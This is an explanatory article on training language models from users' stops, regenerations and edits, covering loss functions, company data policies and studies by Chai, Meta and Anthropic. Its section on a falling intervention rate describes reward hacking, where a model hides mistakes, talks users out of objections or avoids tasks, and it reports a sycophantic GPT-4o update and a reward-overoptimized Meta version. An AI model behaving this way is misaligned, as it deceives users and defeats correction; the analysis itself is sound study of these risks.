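# Training language models on user stops, regenerations and edits

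## What users do with a bad answer, and how a model can be trained on it

A user who dislikes an answer from a language model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or GitHub Copilot, can stop it while it is still appearing, ask for another, or rewrite it themselves. The company that runs the assistant can log these actions and train later versions of the model on them. An intervention here means any action a user takes to halt, replace, reject, revert or correct an assistant's output. Training on interventions grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model according to how people judge its outputs.

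Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter ending a lease, and attaches the lease. The assistant opens with a long explanation of tenancy law. After nine seconds the tenant presses the stop button, then the button for a new answer. The second answer is a usable letter, except that it gives the landlord 30 days' notice where the lease requires 60. The tenant changes the number, deletes an apologetic sentence and sends the letter. The product's log might then hold something like this:

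| Time | Request | Output | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | R1: letter ending a lease (lease attached) | none yet | request |
| 10:14:11 | R1 | A1: unfinished, 160 words on tenancy law | stop |
| 10:14:14 | R1 | A1 | regeneration |
| 10:14:29 | R1 | A2: complete, a letter of 130 words | none |
| 10:17:40 | R1 | A2 | edit: "30 days" changed to "60 days"; one sentence deleted |

In a stop, the user halts an answer before it ends, or halts an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) during its run. In a regeneration, the user asks for a new answer to the same request; some products label the button "retry". An edit is any change the user makes to the assistant's text or code, before or after using it.

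### Feedback that nobody asked for

The tenant never rated anything. The log holds implicit feedback, which is evidence about quality that a company takes from what users do, without asking for a rating. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star score, or a choice between two answers shown side by side.

Companies have good reasons to want implicit feedback. A thumbs-up takes an extra click that doesn't help the user with the task, whereas the tenant had to correct the notice period anyway. The main alternative, paying people to compare answers, is slow and expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a contract of about 500,000 dollars as small, with delivery typically spread over six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Paid annotators also lack the stake of the tenant, who had a real lease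 to check the letter against and a landlord to send it to.

The log's weakness is that it records what users did but not why. The tenant may have stopped the first answer because it was too long or wrong, or because the phone rang. The deleted apology may have been badly written, or deleting it may have been only a matter of taste. Before training, someone at the company has to decide what each act indicates about the answer.

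### From a log to a changed model

Training changes a model's parameters $\theta$, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and it assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ for a request $x$. Interventions can change the policy by providing a target text, a comparison between two outputs, or a score for a single output.

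Supervised fine-tuning uses a target text. If the target consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss is small when the policy gives each target token a high probability, given the request and the tokens before it. In the tenant's case, the obvious target is the edited letter, so the rejected "30" does not appear in the formula. The formula weights every token equally, which means the corrected "60" counts no more than any of the words the tenant left alone.

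A preference pair keeps the rejected text. It consists of two outputs for one request, one of them marked as better than the other. The log above offers some candidates, such as the second answer over the first, or the edited letter over the second answer. Call the better output $y_w$ and the worse one $y_l$. A company can use such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how well users or annotators will receive an output and expresses the prediction as a score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

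$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss falls as the better output's score rises above the worse one's. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the better output leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, so training adjusts the reward model most when it has the order wrong. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, since both may be wrong.

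Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a common goal in RLHF, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy nearer the reference. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Both outputs in a pair answer the same request, so the extra term cancels when this expression replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

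$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the yardstick for both.

Had the tenant stopped the first answer and closed the window, there would be no target text and no pair, only one output and a sign that something went wrong. The policy gradient can use such a signal. It is a training method that makes outputs more likely when they earned more reward. The update in Lambert's account, applied to a whole output, is

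$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \, \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient term is the direction that moves the parameters to make the output $y$ more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes $y$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The number is usually the reward minus a baseline, such as a moving average of recent rewards. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their expected direction. It can also make answers that users leave alone more likely. Suppose a company scores an intervention as −1 and its absence as 0, and users intervene on one answer in five. The average reward is then −0.2, so an answer left alone gets 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, whether the user was satisfied with it or never read it. Some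 algorithms get a more precise baseline by comparing several answers to the same request, but a live product can seldom do this because it normally shows each user one answer.

The reward can come directly from the user's action, as in this example, or from a reward model trained on earlier actions. A reward model can score outputs that no user has seen, which allows far more training from each action, but the errors in its scores also train the policy.

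The basic policy gradient also assumes on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated. After some rounds of training, a model might hardly ever begin a letter with an essay on tenancy law, so a penalty on an old letter that did would teach it little. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, allows for modest differences between the model that produced the data and the one being updated. It weights each old output by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and clips that ratio to limit how far one batch of data can move the policy.

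Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, to mean outputs from the current family of models. He reports research in which such data beat mixtures of answers from many popular models, though he says the need for it "is not well documented". A live product has an advantage over a vendor's contract in collecting this data because its users react to whatever the deployed model has just written, though their reactions start to become outdated when the next version ships.

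### What companies collect, and what they train on

Of the four companies behind the assistants named at the start, GitHub gives the most specific list of the data it may train on. Since 24 April 2026, it has reserved the right to train on interaction data from individual subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data include outputs "accepted or modified by you", thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor and the way a user moves through a project. A modified output is an edit in the sense above. The list does not separately mention dismissed suggestions or stopped answers, although "interactions with Copilot features" is broad enough to cover both. The policy excludes the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub may also share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, for AI development, and it promises in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*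 that a user's opt-out will still apply to data it shares.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, in the version of 18 May 2026, describes the company's data collection more broadly. The usage data it lists include "the features you use and the actions you take", and stops and regenerations would fit that description. However, the policy's explicit statement about training concerns "Content", OpenAI's word for prompts, uploads and other material that users supply. Users can opt out of training, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if they later click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may use the entire conversation for training.

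Anthropic treats a thumbs click in much the same way. It stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Since 8 October 2025, the company may also train on consumer chats and coding sessions if users allow it, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* also lists opt-in programmes and conversations flagged for safety review as sources. None of these documents lists stops, regenerations or edits. A stored conversation does contain the user's next message, so if a tenant typed "the lease says 60 days", the correction would be in the data.

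Google comes closest to saying that it trains a general assistant on usage itself. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, lists "interaction logs" among the data the company collects. When a user leaves the activity setting on, the saved record includes feedback and product usage, and Google trains generative models on that record. Google also sends some chats to human reviewers, who judge the responses and write better ones for training. These rewrites resemble user edits, but trained reviewers make them, and the user may never know about them.

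These statements establish what data the companies may use, but little about how they use it. European rules have forced some further disclosure, because providers must state whether they trained a model on data from user interactions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, confirms that the company trains models on chats with Gemini Apps, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "user interactions with the model" among the training data. Neither document explains whether Google has used regenerations as labels or lowered a reward because a user stopped a response. Anthropic's notice on training describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to one prompt, and does not mention rewards computed from users' clicks.

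The evidence for explicit feedback is firmer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and judged that the new signal had probably contributed. The most detailed public accounts of using implicit feedback as a reward come from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, which trains on how its users respond to the model's suggestions and edits.

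What users do can shape a model even when it isn't used in a reward. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small share of its users and compares them on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It launched the April 2025 update because the people who tried it had responded well. If a company repeatedly releases whichever candidate its users interrupt least, it selects for fewer interruptions, as training against interruptions with a policy gradient would, but more slowly.

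### What a falling rate of interventions could mean

GitHub first trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees. As evidence for its programme, it reports that this brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. An acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that users keep. It rises when suggestions get better, but also when they only look better or when users stop checking them.

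The tenant's log has the same gap. If the second letter had contained the same wrong notice period and the tenant had sent it without opening the lease, the log would end at 10:14:29 with a complete answer and no further action, just as it would for a correct letter. A training method that rewards the absence of interventions would therefore reward the wrong letter as much as a correct one.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The form relevant here is intervention avoidance, which means lowering the rate of interventions in any way other than making fewer errors. A model might turn down the kinds of task on which users often correct it, or talk users out of sound objections. Concealment is intervention avoidance that makes errors harder for the user to notice. For example, a letter that gave "30 days, as clause 12 requires"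 would be just as wrong as the original, but the tenant would be less likely to check.

A model can learn to hide its mistakes without intending to deceive anyone. The policy gradient raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward, and if the model is rewarded when the user doesn't intervene, a well-hidden mistake earns as much as a correct answer. If people stop, regenerate and edit less with a company's new model, the answers may have improved, or users may no longer be intervening when they should.

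## Regenerations, stops and abandoned conversations as labels

To train on the tenant's log, a company has to turn each user action into a label, meaning a number or a comparison that a training loss can use. An edit contains the wording the user wanted, but a regeneration, stop or exit records only that the user asked for another response, cut one off or left.

### Regenerations and the pairs they produce

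People often regenerate an answer because it is wrong, dull or beside the point, but they also do it for variety, and the log entry is the same in both cases. Someone naming a boat may regenerate ten times without disliking any of the suggestions, and on a role-play app, trying out several versions of a scene is part of the fun.

A company can score a regenerated answer 0 and every other answer 1, or it can build a preference pair from the answer the user kept and the one they discarded, such as the tenant's letter and the explanation of tenancy law. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a blog about an unnamed dialogue product, describes a system in which users swipe through alternative replies and continue from one of them. The engineers filter out a lot of noise, then use these choices in DPO and PPO.

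The pair has an advantage over the single score because both answers respond to the same request, so a hard request can't make one look worse than the other. With single scores, a reward model can do fairly well just by recognising which kinds of request lead to regenerations.

Some of the noise in these pairs does limited harm. Suppose 60% of regenerations follow a poor answer and lead to a better one, while the other 40% come from users who wanted variety and choose between the answers at random. The kept answer is then the better one in 80% of pairs. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns a gap where $\sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.8$, so it scores the better answer $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ points higher. Clean data would widen the gap, but the order is still right. Fatigue has a similar effect, because a user who gives up after the fourth attempt keeps the fourth answer,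 whatever its quality. These errors average out if the product generates every attempt in the same way. If it switches to another model or setting for retries, the pairs will favour that model or setting because it came last.

Other errors are biased in one direction, so more data doesn't remove them. The tenant's discarded answer was unfinished, so a reward model could learn to distinguish it from the letter by its missing ending, without learning anything about tenants or leases. The company could drop unfinished answers from its pairs, but it would then lose the answers that users found bad enough to cut short.

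Users also choose between answers based on what they can see at a glance, such as length, tone and format. The tenant kept a letter with the wrong notice period, so training on this pair would make the whole letter, including "30 days", more likely relative to the explanation.

### Why people press stop

A stop comes earlier than a regeneration, and the user doesn't replace the answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude examined each interruption with the surrounding session and grouped the reasons. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code,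 and in 5% they had changed their requirements. The published list doesn't explain the remaining interruptions, about a third of the total.

In roughly a fifth of these interruptions, the output may have had nothing wrong with it. Even the largest group mixes agent errors, such as picking the wrong database, with cases where the developer forgot to mention one. A company that scored every stop as −1 would therefore penalise some good outputs.

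Training a model to avoid stops would also penalise long answers. Suppose the user has a 1% chance each second of stopping the output for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a ringing phone. An answer that takes ten seconds to appear has about a 10% chance of being stopped, and one that takes forty seconds has about a 33% chance. The model would learn to be brief even if every answer were equally good. For agents, the bias would be against hard tasks, since Anthropic found that people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. Comparing each run only with others of similar length and difficulty would reduce the problem, but the company would need a reliable measure of difficulty.

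A stop also doesn't show which part of the answer was at fault. The tenant stopped the first answer after 160 words, but may have given up on it at word 20 and skimmed the rest for a letter. A penalty on the whole fragment applies equally to all 160 words.

The rate of stops depends on the users as well as on the model. In Anthropic's data, people with about ten sessions of experience interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user), while more experienced users do so in about 9%. Experienced users also approve all actions automatically more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% among newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when it goes wrong. The company acknowledges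 that experienced users may also be attempting harder work, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each step.

Either way, a company's stop rate can change even if its model doesn't. If half of all turns come from new users and half from experienced ones, the rates above give an average of 7%. If a surge of sign-ups raises new users' share of turns to 80%, the average falls to 5.8%, a drop of about a sixth. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so shifts like this are plausible.

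Figures from outside Anthropic are close to its own. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. That rate held steady over the months of the study, while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The developers pushed back in writing far more often, after 45.7% of turns, so a company that counted only stops would miss most of the complaints that users typed.

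The two datasets differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied had opted into public logging and may not be typical, which is a reason to be careful with all of these rates.

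Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the pattern one would hope for, but Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic reports the two trends without testing whether one explains the other.

Very little has been published about using stops as training labels. Anthropic presents its figures as a study of how people supervise agents, and doesn't describe training on them. Chai Research and Meta have published the labels they built from chatbot users' behaviour, and neither lists one for stops. Predictions about how a stop-based reward would affect a model therefore rest mostly on the biases above, with no measured case to check them against.

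### When the user leaves

The log ends without a further message both when the tenant closes the window after sending the letter and when another user closes it because three attempts have all been useless.

Even when something has visibly gone wrong in a conversation, the ending seldom shows whether the problem was solved. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions with coding agents for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118 episodes, of which only 9.33% were visibly resolved. In the rest, the developer may have repaired the code by hand, accepted it as it was or given up. The chat log doesn't show which of these happened, because developers leave no message when they silently reject an output or change the code themselves.

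Some failures never reach the dataset. An AI judge gave the sessions in *SWE-chat* an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much lower the average would be if users had also abandoned some sessions that were never captured, and each of those deserved a zero. If these made up 10% of all sessions, the true average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

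The order of events can narrow down why a user pressed stop. The tenant asked for a new answer three seconds after pressing stop, so a ringing phone is an unlikely reason. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that many ended with an interruption before the agent had delivered anything useful. A stop followed by an exit therefore looks like a worse sign than a stop followed by a new instruction. But the judge's input included the interruptions, which may themselves have lowered the ratings.

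The meaning of an exit also depends on the product. Someone who needs a letter may be best served by a single exchange, so a label that treats every exit as a failure would reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation. Treating a long conversation as a success is more reasonable for a companion app, and the most informative public test of these labels took place on one.

### Chai's thirty-day test

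Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company reported on its blog that it was serving more than 70 million responses a day, of which users regenerated about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. It treats all regenerations and edits as signs of a bad response, and edits as the stronger sign because, in its experience, people edit a response only after several failed retries. Because the app is built on role-play, some regenerations surely come from users who wanted another version of the scene.

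Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company turned these acts into labels. Let $m_i$ be the number of messages the user sent after response $i$. The continuation label is

$$y_i^{\text{cont}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so with $K = 1$ a response counts as good if the user replied at all. The retry label $y_i^{\text{retry}}$ is 1 unless the user regenerated the response. A joint label, $y_i^{\text{cont}} \cdot y_i^{\text{retry}}$, is 1 only if the user carried on and did not regenerate. The researchers tried several values of $K$ and found that 2 worked best.

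The continuation label has a built-in error, since every conversation ends and its last $K$ responses always get a 0. Chai's conversations were about 11 responses long, so with $K = 2$ roughly 18% of responses would count as bad even if every user left happy, whereas the retry label has no such minimum.

The researchers trained reward models to predict these labels from the recent conversation and the response. Most of these models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the company had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. The researchers used best-of-N selection instead of training the chatbot to increase the reward. In this method, the chatbot writes $N$ candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Chai usually set $N$ to 4.

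Choosing among $N$ candidate replies limits how much a flawed label can change what users see. The probability that a given reply reaches the user is at most $N$ times the probability that the chatbot writes it in a single attempt, because the reply has to be among the $N$ candidates. With four candidates, a manipulative reply that the chatbot writes once in a thousand attempts can reach users at most four times in a thousand, however highly the reward model scores it. Policy gradient training has no such limit and can make a rare reply common over many updates.

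Best-of-N selection is also unaffected by some of the reward model's errors. All the candidates answer the same message, so if the reward model gives lower scores to all romantic role-play, for example, the ranking stays the same.

The company ran A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing their behavior. It usually measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. When the researchers increased the reward model's training data from 62,000 labelled responses to 24 million, the gain in conversation length over the chatbot without a reward model reached about 50%. Ten times more data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5.

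Conversation length also depended on how quickly the replies arrived. When Irvine and colleagues deliberately delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A reply can therefore get a worse continuation label because the server was slow.

The most important experiment compared three reward models, one trained on each of the continuation, retry and joint labels, with a baseline without a reward model. Each version served a separate group of new users for thirty days. Retention is the share of users still active on day 30, and all figures are changes relative to the baseline.

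| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The continuation label lengthened conversations by far the most and raised retention the least. The retry label hardly lengthened them but raised retention twice as much. The joint label had the highest retention, although its margin of error overlaps with the retry label's, so its lead is uncertain.

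Chai would have missed this under its usual procedure. Irvine and colleagues normally ran a test of conversation length first, because it took only about twelve hours, and ran a thirty-day test only if a reward model beat the previous best. The retry label would have failed the short test because it increased conversation length by 3.6%, compared with 23.6% for the other label. Chai would then have kept the label that was worse for its actual goal, while its dashboards showed steady progress.

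All three reward models cut the retry rate by about 8%. The one trained on continuation did marginally best, which is also odd, because one would expect the model trained to avoid retries to reduce them most. The study doesn't explain this, or why training on the retry label retained more users. The continuation label may favour replies that provoke an answer, such as questions and cliffhangers, while the retry label identifies replies that let the user down, but nobody tested this.

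The star ratings suggest that most of the useful information comes from bad replies. Users gave the top score, four stars, in 84.3% of ratings. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. A model trained to predict three stars or more, and so to avoid only the worst replies, lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

Retention is also a proxy. It matters to a company that depends on returning users, but people may return to an app because it is good for them or because they find it hard to leave, and the study did not measure the accuracy of the replies or the well-being of the users. A later paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention may not match what is of interest. It adds a measure of the average time each visiting user spends, which is open to the same objection.

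Chai has published little on its labels since then. Its *Applied Research* page lists no paper after January 2024. In a more recent announcement, *AI Post Training*, Chai reports continuing gains from using ten times more computing power for reinforcement learning. It trains DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using policy-gradient algorithms. The announcement doesn't mention which user actions, if any, supply the reward. The source of the reward matters more now than in 2023, because Chai is updating the model itself and best-of-N selection no longer limits the reward's effect.

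### Meta's classifiers and the failure of version 12

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what goes wrong when a company trains a model on such signals. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight versions and tested each in a seven-day A/B test. It tracked engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people use the characters, and engagement depth, which measures how much they use them once they start. Seven of the eight improved on the model they replaced.

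The main reward came from a preference model that Meta had trained on annotators' comparisons. Alongside it, the researchers built classifiers to predict what a user would do after a response. These covered whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. If $s$ is 1 when the user performs the act and 0 when they don't, and $u_\theta(x, y)$ is the classifier's score for response $y$ in context $x$, training lowers

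$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u_\theta(x,y)) + (1-s) \log(1 - \sigma(u_\theta(x,y)))\big].$$

The formula works for any user action a product can log. Nie and colleagues report observing regenerations, but they list no classifier for regenerations or stops.

In a small study, the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. But the researchers judged the classifiers unfit to use directly as a reward because of four biases they had found.

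One bias comes from the timing of feedback. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and usually save it for the concrete answer that follows. The classifier therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions, and a model trained on its scores would learn to guess when it should ask.

Thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of conversations, where people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments, so a classifier can score a warm goodbye as a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports what may be the same bias in a chatbot rewarded for replies that a reward model predicted users would mark with a "love" reaction. The study compared two weights on this reward with a baseline, using at least a million prompts for each version. Love reactions rose with the weight, but the most heavily optimised version began to end conversations for no reason.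 Rewarding continuation instead would have pushed the chatbot towards prolonging conversations.

The other two biases concern the conversation around the response. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a classifier can predict reactions by recognising the type without judging the reply. It can also use the user's mood in earlier turns. These errors cancel when a company compares several replies to the same message, as in best-of-N selection, although a classifier that relies on context has learned less about the replies. A bias towards long answers or fond farewells doesn't cancel, because it changes which reply is selected.

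Version 12 scored better than its predecessor on Meta's reward model but was a worse product. Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. On prompts from real users, successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%, and version 12 had 70.7%. In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The win rate on conversations from internal testers had been only 43.7%, an early sign of the problem. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

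The failing score came from a preference model, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgments. Version 12 is therefore evidence about how hard one can optimize any learned reward, and only indirect evidence about users' clicks. Still, the researchers cited it as one reason for keeping the user-behaviour classifiers out of reinforcement learning.

Meta now treats a high win rate as a warning sign. It aims for about 60%, keeps the rate below 65%, and looks for gaps between the results for internal and real users. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15. The threshold is a sensible precaution, but it is based on a handful of releases and one clear failure, and there is little reason to think the same number would suit another product.

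Version 12 had also started to overuse emojis, and a separate experiment showed that correcting the reward model may not fix such habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not directly affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the conversations in the training prompts, whose style the model imitates and then exaggerates. Meta therefore began to clean the prompts as well.

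Meta still uses the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up to help rank responses, but it never trains the model directly against their scores. For each message in a sample of user traffic, a candidate model writes several responses, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a set threshold. Meta then trains the next version on these responses through supervised fine-tuning.

This limits the damage in much the same way as Chai's selection among four replies. Unlike Chai, which left its chatbot unchanged, Meta fine-tunes on the winners and repeats the process with each version, so a small bias in the ranking can build up over successive releases. Nie and colleagues credit the arrangement with keeping win rates below 70%, but they still consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open problem.

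## Edits as training data

When the tenant asked for a new answer, the log recorded only that they wanted something different. Their later edit showed which words they objected to and what they wanted instead. The draft letter contained the sentences "I am giving you 30 days' notice" and "I am sorry for any trouble this may cause you." The tenant changed "30" to "60", deleted the apology and left the other 119 words unchanged.

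A regeneration can also give a direction for training, since a company can pair the answer the user kept with the one they discarded. But the unfinished essay on tenancy law and the finished letter differ in nearly every word, so the pair doesn't identify which differences mattered, whereas the draft and the edited letter differ in only eleven words. The edit may also contain text that the model would rarely have produced, even over many regenerations.

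D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether small differences between paired answers help, using AI revisions in place of user edits. GPT-4 Turbo made small changes to improve the answers that a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave to 32,000 requests. The researchers also paired the small model's answers with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. Training on the revisions raised the small model's score on a benchmark of hard questions by up to 7.65 percentage points, while training on the fresh answers raised it by at most 2.45. On a later version of the benchmark, the gains were much closer, at 5.95 and 5.05 points. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the better text in both cases, so the smaller differences do seem to help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test.

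### Three signals from one edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three ways to learn from an edit. Let $x$ be the request, $y$ the draft and $y'$ the edited text, with $n$ such records in the log. The simplest approach treats each edited text as a target for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{SUP}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

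This objective does not use the draft, and it also trains the policy to reproduce the 119 words that the tenant may only have skimmed.

A preference pair puts the draft back in, as the worse of two outputs. With DPO, the objective is

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PREF}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i, y'_i) - r_\pi(x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Here $r_\pi$ is the score that DPO uses in place of a reward model's score. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

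Everything before the first change is the same in both letters, so its probability cancels out of the comparison. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that compares only the replacement and the original wording, at the point where the output went wrong. For the tenant, this would mean making "60" more likely than "30" after "I am giving you". The paper leaves a systematic test to future work.

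DPO can make both versions less likely, a weakness that matters for texts this similar. Its loss depends only on their relative probability, so this can happen whenever the draft's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred text's probability "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good text. But in experiments with one-word responses, when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the words with the largest gains in probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one.

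D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had mixed results when they used DPO on their revisions. It added at most 0.55 points on one version of the benchmark and 5.05 on the other. Their best results came from a different loss, which they call APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y')\big) + \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y)\big).$$

This loss raises the probability of the revised text and lowers that of the original, each measured relative to the reference model. It suits revisions that are better than what the model would normally write. If a model's answers usually rate nine out of ten, making an answer rated eight more likely could make the model worse, even if the original answer rated only six. A company may run into this problem when it trains a new model on edits to the previous model's drafts.

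The size of an edit can also serve as a cost. Misra and colleagues measure it with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counting in words, the tenant made one substitution and ten deletions, so the cost is 11, or 0.085 for each word of the draft. Coding products have a related measure in how much of the suggested code survives. Training first fits a model $f$ that predicts the cost $c_i$ of each draft,

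$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i,y_i) - c_i\big)^2,$$

and then looks for a policy whose outputs have a low predicted cost:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{RL}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\bar f(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\bar f$ is a pessimistic version of the cost model. It assigns each output the highest cost that any model consistent with the log would predict. This stops the policy from drifting towards unfamiliar text that only appears to have a low cost. The second term keeps the policy close to the reference model.

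Edit distance is a crude measure of how bad a draft was. In the tenant's letter, the apology adds ten times as much to the distance as the wrong notice period, though the notice period could cost the tenant a month's rent and the apology was a matter of taste. Edit distance can also be smaller between unlike texts than between similar ones. *PREDICT* (2024) gives an example with three summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. Two are haiku from the same prompt, and the third is a single short sentence. By Levenshtein distance, one haiku is closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

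### When each signal works best

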